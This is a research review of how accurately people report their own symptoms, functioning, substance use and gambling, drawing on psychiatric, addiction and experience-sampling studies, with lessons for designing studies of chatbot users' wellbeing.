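| 2 (minimal) | 258 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 40.2 |
| 3 (mild) | 387 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 40.0 |
| 4 (moderate) | 339 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 41.4 |
| 5 (moderate-severe) | 80 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 44.4 |
| 6–7 (severe or extreme) | 58 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 49.1 |

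For the 90% of patients rated 4 or lower, the two average severity ratings were within 0.6 points of each other. For the remaining 10%, they differed by 1.5 to 2 points. After adjustment for symptoms, this group also reported mental health 8.6 points higher than the other patients, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

Some of that difference may be real. Clinicians also rated these patients as less depressed, and a patient who doesn't believe he is ill may be less distressed than one who does.

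Lysaker and colleagues, some of whom worked for the drug maker Alkermes, conclude that poor insight is an uncommon threat to self-report. This may be too optimistic for patients in general, since people who agree to join a drug trial may have better insight than those who refuse. How much poor insight matters also depends on the size of the effect under study. If 10% of one group had insight this poor and nobody in the other group did, a difference of 8.6 points would shift the comparison by about 0.07 standard deviations. That shift is small for a study of antipsychotic drugs, but the fall in loneliness in the deactivation trial was only 0.10.

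### Mania

Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, usually as part of bipolar disorder. A manic person can therefore look healthy on a wellbeing questionnaire even when they answer accurately.

Insight also gets worse as mania becomes more severe. *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* (Chang and Huang, 2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between the severity of mania and poor insight in 52 hospital patients in Taiwan. The scoring exaggerates this link. Most items on the insight scale concern a particular symptom, and score 0 if the patient doesn't have it, 1 if they are fully aware of it and up to 5 if they are unaware of it. A patient with few symptoms therefore gets a good score regardless of how self-aware they are.

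Three items avoid this problem. They cover whether patients know that they have the disorder, what they think of their medication and whether they recognise the illness's social consequences. For these items, the correlation with severity was only 0.37 after adjustment for cognitive ability. Even that may be slightly too high, because the mania scale also includes an item on insight. But the researchers waited until patients were settled enough to interview, on average 22 days after admission, so the study provides little evidence about mania at its worst.

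Meyer, Crist and colleagues write in *Are existing self-ratings of acute manic symptoms in adults reliable and valid?* that the assumption that manic patients cannot report their symptoms delayed the development of self-rating scales. Several now exist, and *Systematic Review of Symptom Assessment Measures for Use in Measurement-Based Care* places the Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale among the patient-completed measures with the highest clinical utility, though a scale can be useful in a clinic without being very accurate.

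The evidence that people can track their own mania is thin. *Electronic self-monitoring of mood using IT platforms in adult patients* found seven articles that compared patients' electronic mood ratings with clinicians' ratings of mania. Two, with 64 patients, found that the ratings rose and fell together. Another, with 18 patients, found a link after six weeks of self-monitoring but none at the start. Perhaps the patients learned to recognise their symptoms, but with so few people the change could easily be due to chance. NeuRA's *Outcome assessments* (2021), a factsheet from an Australian research institute, describes electronic self-monitoring as reliable for depression but not for mania.

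In *Mobile App–Based Self-Report Questionnaires for the Assessment and Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2021) are more positive. In all four validation studies they found, patients' mood ratings in an app were associated with clinical assessments. These findings are compatible because people with bipolar disorder also have depressive episodes, so their mood ratings could match a clinician's overall even if they report mania badly.

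### Depression

Depressed people seem to report their symptoms fairly well. Meyer and colleagues note that self-ratings and clinicians' ratings of depression correlate substantially, and NeuRA describes electronic self-monitoring as similar to established clinical scales. This evidence concerns the severity of depression and doesn't establish that patients and clinicians would agree on how much someone has improved. Response shift during treatment could lead them to judge the improvement differently.

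Harris and colleagues found 12 papers on depression and self-assessment in schizophrenia, and nine reported a link. Patients who were more depressed rated their abilities lower. Their ratings were either closer to informants' ratings than other patients' were, or too low.

Depression may make people more realistic, or it may lower all their ratings, which can look like realism in a group where overrating is common. If depression lowers ratings by a point, a patient who normally overrates her functioning by a point becomes accurate by accident, while one who is normally accurate now underrates herself. Harris and colleagues cite a study from outside schizophrenia in which people's ratings of their own cognition became more accurate as their depression eased. That favours a general lowering of ratings, because if depression sharpened people's judgement, recovery should have made them less accurate.

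The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Several earlier studies measured depression by self-report as well, so a habit of giving gloomy answers could have produced the link. Rocca and colleagues used clinicians' ratings of depression instead and found no association with the gap between patients' and caregivers' reports. Bucci and colleagues used the same clinician scale and found a small association for cognition.

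In a chatbot study, changes in mood can distort users' answers about how well they function. If a chatbot relieves some users' depression, they may rate their work and relationships more highly even though neither has changed, while users it makes depressed may report problems at work that their colleagues wouldn't recognise. Researchers who want to know whether users function better therefore need facts such as days worked or people met, as well as ratings.

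### Dementia

People can be poorly aware of their impairment even early in dementia. Rocca and colleagues cite research on mild cognitive impairment and very mild Alzheimer's disease in which people who did worse on cognitive tests tended to underestimate their impairment. Memory loss makes this worse because people can't count mistakes they have forgotten.

Quality of life is harder to check than memory. If a husband rates his wife's quality of life lower than she does, she may be unaware of what she has lost, or his grief over that loss may be lowering his rating. He can see whether she still manages the shopping but not whether she enjoys her days, so using his answers instead of hers would introduce a different source of error.

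### Why better insight can lower a score

People with schizophrenia who have better insight tend to report slightly worse wellbeing. *Is good insight associated with depression among patients with schizophrenia?* (2015) pooled 59 studies and found a correlation of 0.14 between insight and depression, so insight accounts for about 2% of the variation in depression between patients. NeuRA's *Insight* (2022) reports a similarly small association between better insight and poorer quality of life. Researchers call this the insight paradox, because better insight also goes with milder illness and better functioning.

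Part of the reason may be that people become depressed when they realise they have a chronic and stigmatised illness, as *The association between insight and depressive symptoms in schizophrenia* suggests. *The Psychosocial Impact of Insight Paradox and Internalized Stigma* adds that people with good insight also recognise the prejudice they face. If so, their lower scores accurately reflect that they feel worse. Depression may also make people readier to accept that they are ill.

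A score can also fall because someone's judgement has recovered. A man who has lost his job and stopped seeing his friends, but believes he is on the verge of a great discovery, might rate his functioning at 8 out of 10. A month later the delusion has gone and he rates it at 4. He is still unemployed and alone, so his functioning hasn't changed, and only the second rating was right. His mood may have dropped too, in which case a lower mood rating would reflect a real loss of wellbeing.

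Long-term studies are mixed on whether gaining insight lowers people's scores. In *Modeling the Longitudinal Effects of Insight on Depression, Quality of Life*, Ehrminger, Urbach and colleagues (2019) followed 738 French patients for a year. Better insight at the start predicted a decline in self-reported quality of life and an increase in depression, but neither quality of life nor depression predicted changes in insight. Half of the patients dropped out, though they had resembled those who stayed.

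Lopez-Morinigo, Diaz-Caneja and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in insight and outcome over the early course of first-episode psychosis*, studied 443 people who received an antipsychotic drug for four weeks. At the start, those with better insight reported slightly lower wellbeing (correlation −0.11). By the fourth week, insight had improved in 54% of patients, average wellbeing had risen and the correlation had disappeared. Patients whose insight improved did not report lower wellbeing as a result.

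The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, patients who started with better insight later reported worse wellbeing. Only Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues tested whether an improvement in insight lowered wellbeing, and they found that it did not. But their patients were also recovering from psychosis, which could have raised wellbeing enough to hide a small drop. A fall in someone's wellbeing score can mean that their judgement has recovered, but there is too little evidence for researchers to assume this whenever a result is unwelcome.

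This possibility matters most in deactivation experiments. Suppose that heavy chatbot users overrate their functioning by 0.15 standard deviations, and that giving up the chatbot removes this error and improves their actual functioning by 0.10. Their reported functioning would change by 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so a helpful break would look slightly harmful. Recovered judgement would be a reasonable explanation if their sleep and attendance at work had improved over the same period, but not if those had also got worse.

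### Which answers hold up

People with poor insight tend to be more accurate about concrete things that others can see. In one study that Harris and colleagues reviewed, personal care was the only area of functioning where patients' and informants' ratings correlated above 0.30. Rocca and colleagues found agreement of 0.95 on using a telephone and 0.96 on travelling without getting lost, but only 0.78 on taking part in groups. This contrast arises partly because nearly everyone could use a telephone, which left little room for disagreement.

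It also helps to ask about something the person is doing now. Patients' ratings of their work skills differed between those who currently had a job and those who did not, but not between those who had worked in the past and those who had not. In another study, patients estimated their performance immediately after each part of a cognitive test, and their estimates tracked their results on three of the four parts. Harris and colleagues recommend asking about specific behaviour as soon as possible after it occurs.

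There are exceptions. One study found that patients and informants disagreed about work and community activities but agreed about relationships. In another, patients who reported having done various financial tasks did no better on tests of financial skill than patients who had not. Their reports may still have been accurate, since someone can correctly remember paying a bill and be bad at managing money.

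For a chatbot study, "What time did you fall asleep last night?" is therefore a better question than "Does the chatbot affect your sleep?" The second requires users to notice a change, remember how they slept before and identify the cause. People with poor insight may fail at any of these steps.

It is hard to establish whether errors in self-report grow with severity. In the hoarding study, veterans with more clutter under-rated it more, and Rocca and colleagues found that patients overrated their functioning most when their caregivers rated it lowest. But both studies calculated the error by comparing the self-report with the same outside rating they used to measure severity. If an assessor rates a room as messier than it is, both the clutter and the under-reporting appear to increase. Random errors in the outside ratings would therefore produce some of this pattern on their own, as Rocca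 and colleagues partly acknowledge.

Lysaker and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared self-reported mental health directly with symptoms. Among patients who were at most moderately ill (a PANSS total below 90), the mental health score fell by 2.6 points for every 10-point rise in symptoms. Above 90 there was no detectable relationship, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a slope as steep as the one below 90. Self-report seems to have tracked the illness up to a certain severity and then largely stopped. A study that uses a questionnaire to find its most severely affected participants could therefore miss some of them.

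This evidence applies directly only to the few chatbot users who become psychotic, manic or severely depressed. Most users have no disorder and lack some of the likely causes of poor insight. *Relationship of poor insight to neurocognition, social cognition, and psychiatric symptoms* (2020) notes that earlier meta-analyses linked poor insight in schizophrenia more closely to positive symptoms, such as delusions and hallucinations, than to weak cognition. Realising that one talks to a chatbot too much would also probably hurt less than accepting a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Since 90% of the patients in a schizophrenia trial rated their illness about as their physicians did, severe misjudgement among ordinary users would be surprising.

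Rocca and colleagues cite research showing that healthy people also tend to overestimate their abilities, and that those who perform worst overestimate them most. A bias that chatbot users and non-users share would not distort a comparison between them. But psychiatric studies mostly measure people's accuracy at one moment, and they can't show whether months of chatbot use would make a healthy person less accurate.

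## What addiction research shows about when people report accurately

Psychiatric researchers mostly check patients' accounts against another person's judgement, which may also be wrong. Addiction researchers can often use better evidence, because alcohol and drugs leave traces in blood, urine, saliva and hair, and gambling companies store every bet. These records have faults, but they aren't distorted by embarrassment or bad memory.

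### Drug reports and drug tests

*Self-reported illicit drug use in research and considerations for the future* (Connections, 2023) summarises an analysis by Bharat and colleagues, which pooled 207 studies that had both asked people about illegal drug use and tested a biological sample. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was above 0.79 for all the comparisons. Specificity was generally high, but sensitivity varied with the drug, the type of sample and the setting.

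Four studies show how wide that variation can be. Cowan, D'Onofrio and colleagues (2025), in *Drug Use After Emergency Department‐Initiated Injectable Buprenorphine*, studied 100 people with opioid addiction in American emergency departments, before they were injected with a treatment drug and again a week later. *Demographic and clinical profiles of drug-induced psychosis* covers German patients, *Crystal methamphetamine use in British Columbia, Canada* covers users of harm-reduction services, and *Validity of self-reported substance use* includes 607 members of an Iranian youth cohort. The table gives the sensitivity of self-report, measured against drug tests.

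| People asked | Cannabis | Stimulants | Opioids | Sedatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency patients, before treatment | 79% | 71% (cocaine), 77% (methamphetamine) | Not comparable | 24% |
| The same patients, a week later | 48% | 58% (cocaine), 73% (methamphetamine) | 61% | 0% |
| German patients with drug-induced psychosis | 92% | 88% | 91% | 32% |
| Canadian harm-reduction clients | – | 86% (methamphetamine) | – | – |
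| Iranian youth cohort | 10% | 0% (amphetamine) | 39% (opium), 20% (methadone) | – |

The German patients were psychotic, yet for most drugs about nine in ten of those who tested positive had reported using the drug. Someone with delusions of persecution can still remember smoking cannabis. The low figure for sedatives may not reflect dishonesty, since hospital staff often give them to agitated patients and street drugs can contain them without the buyer's knowledge. In Iran, fear of punishment or shame probably explains much of the under-reporting.

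Cowan and colleagues' results raise a different concern, because reporting got worse after treatment. Some of the drop is due to the method. Before treatment, patients described the previous seven days using an interviewer's calendar, but afterwards they answered daily text surveys about the past 24 hours. Cannabis can also stay in urine long after someone stops using it, so a patient who truthfully reported no use could still test positive. The numbers were also small (14 of 29 people for cannabis in the second week). But patients who have just accepted help may also be reluctant to admit they are still using drugs.

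Drug tests have other flaws as a check on self-reports. In *Substance use assessment*, 53.3% of participants reported using cannabis, but only 42.7% had a positive hair test. Hair tests often miss occasional cannabis use, so the reports were probably closer to the truth. *Prevalence and Misreporting of Illicit Drug Use* compared music festivals in Sweden and Belgium. Tests found more drug use than people reported in Sweden, but less in Belgium. An estimate of how accurately people report in one country may therefore be badly wrong for another.

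### Alcohol reports and blood tests

A breath test detects alcohol only for some hours after drinking, so it can't check what someone says about the past month. For longer periods, researchers increasingly use phosphatidylethanol (PEth), a substance that forms in the blood when people drink. Its level reflects how much someone has drunk over roughly the past two to four weeks.

*High Rates of Biomarker-Confirmed Alcohol Use Among Pregnant Women Living With HIV* covers 418 pregnant and non-pregnant women in South Africa and Uganda. Of these, 28.5% said they had drunk alcohol in the past three months and 37.8% had PEth in their blood. Since 42.6% were positive on at least one measure, 23.7% must have been positive on both (28.5 + 37.8 − 42.6). The sensitivity of self-report was therefore about 63% (23.7 / 37.8). The 4.8% who reported drinking but tested negative may have reported accurately,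 because they could have drunk two months earlier and the PEth might no longer have been detectable.

Estimates of under-reporting vary widely, even among people with liver disease. *Integrating Phosphatidylethanol to Enhance Alcohol Quantification in Steatotic Liver Disease* cites a review of 279 American patients' records in which 58% had under-reported their drinking. In a research study of 391 overweight or obese adults, only 16% had. The careful calendar interview used with the second group may explain the lower rate, but those adults may also have had less drinking to hide.

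When most people in a sample don't drink, a questionnaire can agree with a urine test nearly every time and still miss many of the drinkers. In *Self-reported and Point-of-Care Biomarkers of Substance Use Measures Among Older Adults*, questionnaires about unhealthy drinking agreed with a urine test for 81.7% of people, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.3.

### When one group discloses less

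Under-reporting becomes differential error when people in one arm of a trial disclose less than people in the other. Imagine a treatment for heavy drinking that has no effect, so 40% of people in each arm still drink heavily at the end. Of these heavy drinkers, 90% admit it in the control arm but only 70% do in the treatment arm, perhaps because those in treatment don't want to disappoint their counsellor. Assume nobody else reports drinking heavily.

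reported use = true use × share disclosed

Control arm: 40% × 0.90 = 36%

Treatment arm: 40% × 0.70 = 28%

The useless treatment appears to reduce heavy drinking by 8 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each arm, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 trials.

Researchers could correct this by testing a random sample of people in each arm. If they learned that disclosure was 90% in one arm and 70% in the other, they could divide the reported rates by those figures and recover the true 40% in both. But if they applied a single figure of 80% from an earlier study to both arms, they would get 45% and 35%, and the false effect would grow from 8 to 10 points.

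*Effect of two counseling interventions on self-reported alcohol consumption* (Hahn, Fatch and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that closely resembles this example. The researchers randomly assigned 269 people with HIV in Uganda who reported unhealthy drinking to brief advice or one of two counselling programmes. Both programmes had two in-person sessions. One added regular calls from a counsellor, and the other added automated messages. The table shows the results over the six- and nine-month visits, adjusted for sex and baseline differences.

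| | Brief advice | Counselling and live calls | Counselling and automated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported drinking days in the past 21 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Unhealthy drinking by questionnaire | 68% | 39% | 43% |
| PEth at a level suggesting unhealthy drinking | 77% | 73% | 81% |
| Average PEth (ng/mL) | 529 | 492 | 560 |

People who received counselling reported drinking on less than half as many days as the others, but blood tests showed no clear difference. If PEth, a blood marker of alcohol use, had fallen in proportion to reported drinking days, the live-call group would have averaged about 300 ng/mL less than the brief-advice group. Its average was only 36 ng/mL lower, with a 95% interval from 118 higher to 190 lower. Counselling may still have reduced drinking slightly, but not by as much as people reported.

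In later interviews, participants described feeling ashamed when they hadn't cut down and staff asked whether they had. Hahn and colleagues suspect that people gave the answers they thought were expected. The researchers also gave every participant a questionnaire that measures the tendency to present oneself favourably. Scores rose during the trial, but by about the same amount in all three groups, so a researcher who relied on the questionnaire to detect differences in misreporting between the groups would have found no sign of them.

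Treatment may also make people more open. Rosengren, Beadnell and colleagues (2012), in *Reports of past alcohol and drug use*, studied 8,387 Americans, most of whom had been referred to a course for impaired driving. Participants reported their drinking and drug use for the 30 days before the course, then answered the same questions about the same 30 days when the course ended. Many gave the same answers, but those who changed them mostly reported more use the second time. There was no blood test to show which answers were right. The course may have made people more honest, or it may have taught them to remember their drinking as worse than it was.

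*Maternal substance use and integrated treatment programs for women* likewise cites evidence that people who have had treatment may be more willing to admit drug use than people who haven't. This can hide a real benefit of treatment. If treatment cut heavy drinking from 40% to 30% and raised the share of heavy drinkers who admit it from 70% to 95%, reported heavy drinking would be 28% in the control group and 28.5% in the treatment group.

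### What makes people more accurate

In the 207 studies, participants' reports of drug use generally matched test results better when they had no reason to expect bad consequences from admitting it. Rosengren and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidentiality and being sober when answering also improved accuracy. They point out that full confidentiality may be impossible when a court has ordered the assessment.

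It is less clear whether people report more accurately in randomised trials. Bharat and colleagues found better agreement in trials than in other studies, while *Validity of Timeline Follow-Back for self-reported use of cannabis* (2012), an earlier meta-analysis, found worse agreement. Neither result shows whether a particular trial is biased, because that depends on whether accuracy differs between its arms.

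Another approach is to make people think that lying is pointless. In a bogus pipeline, researchers claim to be able to detect false answers but can't. *Unraveling honest responding* describes an experiment by Ward and King in which a researcher taped sensors to each participant's cheek and wrist and connected them to a machine that lit up. One group heard that the sensors measured muscle activity, while the other heard that they detected muscle movements linked to deception. The second group also took a fake calibration test.

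Evidence is mixed on whether people report drug use more accurately when researchers falsely tell them that a test will follow. Johnson (2014), in *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, reports no improvement among adolescents or in a meta-analysis, but some improvement in a later study and among pregnant women. The method also requires deceiving participants and is impractical in a large survey. Telling participants truthfully that a test will follow avoids the deception. Neither approach helps when people sincerely misremember.

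For memory, the standard tool is the Timeline Followback, an interview built around a calendar. It usually goes like this:

1. The interviewer gives the person a calendar of the period, such as the last 30 days, and explains what counts as one drink.
2. The person marks events they remember well, such as paydays, birthdays, trips and illnesses.
3. They fill in long stretches with a regular pattern, such as a week without alcohol or two beers every weekday.
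4. They go through the remaining days one at a time, using the marked events to work out how much they drank on each.
5. The interviewer asks about gaps and contradictions, then adds up the drinking days and the drinks.

The Timeline Followback replaces a hard question ("How often did you drink last month?") with many easier ones. The 2012 meta-analysis concluded that the method validly detects illegal drug use among people with substance use disorders, with better agreement among those who had no other psychiatric disorder. But the misleading figures for drinking days in the Ugandan trial also came from a Timeline Followback. A calendar can help people remember what they drank, but they may still be unwilling to report it.

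Accuracy may also change during a study. *Phosphatidylethanol as an outcome measure in treatment aimed at controlled drinking* analysed 181 Swedish patients and found that the correlation between reported drinking and PEth rose from 0.42 at the start to 0.69 after two years. Patients may have learned to keep track of their drinking or come to trust the staff. The correlation could also have risen because drinking had come to vary more between patients, which makes them easier to rank correctly.

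### Gambling losses and account records

Gambling is the closest parallel to chatbot use, because in both cases the company records the behaviour as it happens. Heirene, Wang and Gainsbury (2021), in *Accuracy of Self-Reported Gambling Frequency and Outcomes*, asked customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost in the past 30 days, and gave them two worked examples of how to calculate it. Of the 514 who answered, only 21 (4%) were within 10% of the true figure, and 65% underestimated their losses. Of the 652 who reported how many bets they had placed, 7% were within 10% of the true number, and 70% gave a number that was too low.

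People may misreport their spending even when they know their answers will be checked. In *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers’ Understanding of Past & Future Spending*, Santos, Heirene and colleagues (2025) told slot-machine players at a Sydney club that their answers would be linked to the club's records. Only 4 of 153 players came within 10% of their recorded spending. This suggests that people often don't know what they have spent, though the comparison was harsh. The study's worked examples counted the money a player put into a machine, whereas the records counted total turnover, which normally includes winnings that the player bets again.

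A Norwegian study seems much more reassuring, but it defined accuracy loosely. *Self-Reported Losses Versus Actual Losses in Online Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2016) compared 1,335 players' estimates of their losses over one month with their account records. The median reported loss was 1,000 kroner and the median actual loss was 1,027. Auer and Griffiths classed 74% of the estimates as correct, 17% as too pessimistic and 9% as too optimistic. But they counted an estimate as correct if it was wrong by no more than the player's average monthly loss. Someone who usually lost 1,000 kroner, and lost 1,000 that month, could answer anything from 0 to 2,000 and be counted as correct.

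That rule also makes underestimates hard to find. This player would have to claim a win to be classed as too optimistic, and only 50 people claimed one. The typical error was still an underestimate, equal to 15% of a player's average loss, or 27% for people who mainly played casino games. But some errors were unflattering. Of the 71 players who had won money, 53 said they had lost, which confusion explains better than vanity.

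Deposits may be easier to remember than bets because people make fewer of them. In Auer, Hopfgartner and colleagues' *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* (2023), 639 players estimated their deposits fairly accurately, though those who had deposited most tended to underestimate. However, the researchers had first removed everyone who answered zero. These answers made up more than half of the records, and all were wrong, since every player in the data had made a deposit. Some of these people had probably just clicked through the question, but any who truly believed they had deposited nothing were among the worst underestimators.

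*How accurate are self-reports?* (2026) describes a Finnish population survey linked to a gambling company's records. The average report was close to the records because large overestimates and underestimates offset one another, but few individuals reported accurately. Self-reports could therefore be good enough to estimate a country's total gambling and still be useless for deciding whether a particular person gambles too much.

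Reporting errors that grow with use can also distort estimates of how much use is safe. If harm begins at a real loss of $200 a month, but people who lose that much report $100, researchers will set the limit at $100. A study of chatbot use would have the same problem if heavy users underestimated their hours.

A calendar may also help gamblers report accurately. *Trusting the Self-Reports of Problem Gamblers* tested the Timeline Followback, a calendar method, by interviewing people twice, two to three weeks apart. According to Auer and colleagues, the two accounts of days and money spent gambling agreed well, though people reported more gambling the second time. This agreement shows consistency, but not necessarily accuracy, because people may have repeated the same mistake.

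### Concealment and impaired self-awareness

A man who tells his doctor he has stopped drinking may be lying, or he may have forgotten three evenings at a bar. His answer is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Privacy and the promise of a test can encourage him to admit only the drinking he remembers, while a calendar can help him remember the rest if he is willing to report it.

Addiction researchers also study impaired self-awareness, which involves more than forgetting. *The neural correlates of illness awareness in addiction* lists the same three parts of insight as Chen and Gao, plus awareness of the harmful consequences. A drinker can report every drink correctly and still not see that his drinking is ruining his marriage. A blood test would confirm his account but would not detect this lack of awareness.

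Scott Moeller, Rita Goldstein and colleagues tried to measure self-awareness by comparing people's choices with their own reports of those choices. In their task, people choose repeatedly between kinds of picture, including drug-related, pleasant, unpleasant and neutral ones, then say which kind they chose most often. In a 2010 experiment, cocaine users whose urine showed recent use were less accurate about their choices than healthy volunteers.

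*The Impaired Response Inhibition and Salience Attribution Model of Drug Addiction*, a review by researchers who developed the picture-choice task, reports that people addicted to tobacco, cocaine, methamphetamine or opioids are biased towards drug pictures. Choosing drug pictures over pleasant ones was linked to current and later drug use among people with cocaine addiction, and to dropping out of treatment among people with heroin addiction. In a related task, cocaine users favoured the option linked to cocaine even when a neutral option paid the same or slightly more.

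These links are evidence that the choices mean something, but they don't show that a mismatch between choices and statements measures self-awareness. The final question requires people to remember a long series of choices, so poor memory could also produce a mismatch. Someone may also know that they mostly picked drug pictures and be embarrassed to admit it. Looking at a picture also isn't the same as wanting the drug. The review reports that recently detoxified inpatients with severe alcohol addiction avoided pictures of alcohol, which could reflect an effort to stay sober.

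People with addictions often know what they want. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* describes experiments in which cocaine users' willingness to choose the drug over money depended on the dose. They also reported wanting cocaine strongly during binges, so what they said at least roughly matched what they did.

*A Triadic Neurocognitive Approach to Addiction for Clinical Interventions* describes an experiment by Brevers and colleagues in which people judged whether strings followed the rules of an artificial grammar and rated their confidence after each judgement. Problem gamblers were worse at telling their good decisions from their bad ones. They had little reason to be embarrassed about how sure they felt about a made-up grammar, or to hide it, so this looks like a real failure of self-assessment. The experiment doesn't show whether the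 same people also misjudge their sleep or their marriages.

### What carries over to chatbot studies

Researchers can check how much someone uses a chatbot against usage logs, much as they check bets against account records. To encourage candor, as addiction studies do, they should make sure participants know that neither the company nor their employer will see their individual answers, and that reporting a lapse won't cost them money. A calendar can help participants recall nights of poor sleep or days when they saw friends. The practice of interviewing people when they are sober may translate to not asking about wellbeing during a chatbot session or just after one, though none of these studies tested that.

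Researchers can't check reports of wellbeing against an objective measure like a urine test. This means they can't calculate the sensitivity of the answer "I am satisfied with my life" and divide by it to recover the true figure, as they could in the 36% and 28% example. They also can't assume that people who misreport their chatbot use misreport their mood to the same degree. In the Ugandan trial, people who received counselling reported far less drinking than the others, but they didn't report taking their HIV medication more reliably. The bias seems to have been strongest on the subject the counsellors had asked them to change. In a trial where people are asked to cut down on a chatbot, their reports of how much they use it are therefore the most suspect, but researchers can correct these with usage logs. If participants are told that cutting down will make them happier, their reports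 of happiness are suspect too, and usage logs can't correct those.

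## Experience sampling and questionnaires that detect changed standards

Researchers can still make people's reports of their own happiness more trustworthy. They can ask how people feel right now, so that people don't have to remember and summarize the past two weeks, and they can add questions that show whether people's standards have changed.

In experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, a person's phone sends them a few short questions daily or several times a day. The questions are about how they feel now or have felt in the last few hours.

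### Setting up the prompts

Prompts can arrive at fixed times, at random times or after a particular event. Vachon, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance and Retention With the Experience Sampling Method*, pooled 79 studies that covered psychosis, depression and bipolar disorder. People answered about 7 percentage points more prompts on a fixed schedule than on a semi-random one, where each prompt comes at a random time within a set part of the day.

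People can plan around a fixed prompt schedule. Vachon and colleagues cite a study with fixed prompts in which participants became more likely to be alone as the study went on, perhaps because they went somewhere quiet to answer. That change in behavior would bias a study of loneliness, so semi-random prompts are usually the safer choice for chatbot research.

Event-triggered prompts suit events that random prompts would miss. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, give the example of arguments with a spouse, which rarely coincide with one of five daily prompts. Participants often have to start these reports themselves. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment*, for example, mentions smokers who fill in a survey after each cigarette. When reporting depends on participants in this way, the researcher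 can't tell how many events went unreported.

A device that detects the event removes this problem. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, a wristband triggered questions after 20 minutes of sitting or 5 minutes of walking, and the 626 participants were somewhat more likely to answer these than random prompts. A phone could similarly trigger questions when someone opens or closes a chatbot.

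The evidence on how many prompts to send is mixed. In the studies Vachon and colleagues pooled, the share of prompts answered was about 1 percentage point lower for each extra daily prompt. But *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* lists experiments that assigned people to different numbers of prompts, in most cases between 1 and 12 a day, and found no difference in the share answered. The experiments are better evidence because the pooled studies may differ in many ways besides the number of prompts. Long surveys may reduce response rates more than frequent ones. Stone and colleagues cite evidence that people answer fewer prompts when each has 60 questions instead of 30.

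Few people will answer five prompts a day for a year, so researchers who want to follow people for that long can send prompts in bursts of one or two weeks, with months between bursts. *Ecological momentary assessment versus retrospective assessment for measuring change* prompted patients for one week before and one week after a heart procedure that usually improves quality of life. Patients answered 76% of the prompts, and their momentary answers detected the change better than questionnaires that asked them to look back over the same weeks.

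A chatbot study could send participants five prompts a day for one week at the start, and again for one week every three months for a year. Over those five weeks, each participant would receive 175 prompts and, at one minute each, spend about three hours answering them.

Each question should specify the moment it asks about. *Biased Affective Forecasting* asked students, "To what extent are you experiencing positive emotions at this moment?", with answers from 0 to 100. Researchers can't just replace "in the last two weeks" with "right now" in a standard questionnaire, because the period changes what people think the question is about. Stone and colleagues describe a study in which people asked about anger over the past year thought of rare, intense episodes, while people asked about the past week thought of everyday irritation.

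Participants also need training. In an experiment by Stone and colleagues, 68% of people with minimal training said they had rated the moment before the prompt, as instructed, compared with 98% of those trained more thoroughly.

A single answer is a weak measure of someone's general state. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* found a correlation of only −0.27 between first-day ratings of momentary happiness and scores on a standard depression questionnaire. Both depressed and healthy people have good and bad hours, so the useful figure is a person's average over many prompts.

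### What momentary questions fix

Stone and colleagues divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, retrieving the relevant information, summarising that information and choosing a response. Asking about the present mainly helps with retrieval. *Are Retrospective Assessments Means of People's Experiences* explains that people tend to give too much weight to striking and recent experiences when they look back. This can happen within a single day, so answers about the hours since the last prompt can also be affected.

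When people can't remember how they felt, they rely on general beliefs about themselves. Someone who is convinced that a chatbot has made him calmer may therefore report a calm fortnight. If a prompt reaches him while he is shouting at his children, he has less need to rely on that belief because he can report what he is feeling at the time.

Recalled ratings still have some value. Stone and colleagues note that people's memories of pain predict some of their later behaviour better than the average of their momentary ratings does. Life satisfaction is also by definition a considered judgement, so researchers can't replace a question about it with repeated mood ratings.

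Experience sampling does much less to correct the other failures of self-report. A participant can hide a relapse as easily when answering phone prompts as in an interview, and a manic person who feels wonderful will say so at every prompt.

Changed standards could also distort experience sampling. Stone and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which some groups received more painful pressure than others. The groups' average pain ratings did not differ, because people rated each stimulus relative to the range they had experienced. If people rate mood the same way, someone whose whole life has become lonelier might still rate an ordinary day in the middle of the scale. Nobody has shown that this happens with mood ratings in daily life, but if it does, prompting people more often won't reveal it.

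### Evidence from psychosis, depression and drug use

Many people with serious mental illness can manage experience sampling. The table shows the average share of prompts that different groups answered. The figures for addiction come from *Compliance with ecological momentary assessment protocols in substance users* (Jones, Remmerswaal and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 126 studies. The other figures come from Vachon and colleagues.

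| Group | Prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Healthy comparison groups | 83% |
| Bipolar disorder | 83% |
| Depression | 82% |
| Psychotic disorders | 72% |
| Substance users, not dependent | 76% |
| Substance users, dependent | 70% |

It matters more whether the answers are right. In *The feasibility and validity of ambulatory self-report of psychotic symptoms* (2012), Palmier-Claus, Ainsworth and colleagues asked people with psychosis, or at high risk of it, to answer questions on a phone six times a day for a week. An interviewer who hadn't seen the answers rated the same symptoms. The phone answers correlated with the interviewer's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8 for delusions, hallucinations, suspiciousness, anxiety and hopelessness. Four other items, all about behaviour the interviewer could observe, showed no significant correlation.

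That pattern makes the correlations less reassuring. An interviewer learns about hallucinations mostly by asking the patient, so the phone and interview ratings can contain the same mistake. When the interviewer could observe a symptom directly, the two ratings did not agree. The researchers also used the first interview to choose which delusions to ask each patient about on the phone, which probably helped those answers match. But the analysis included only 36 people, so some of the missing correlations could be due to chance.

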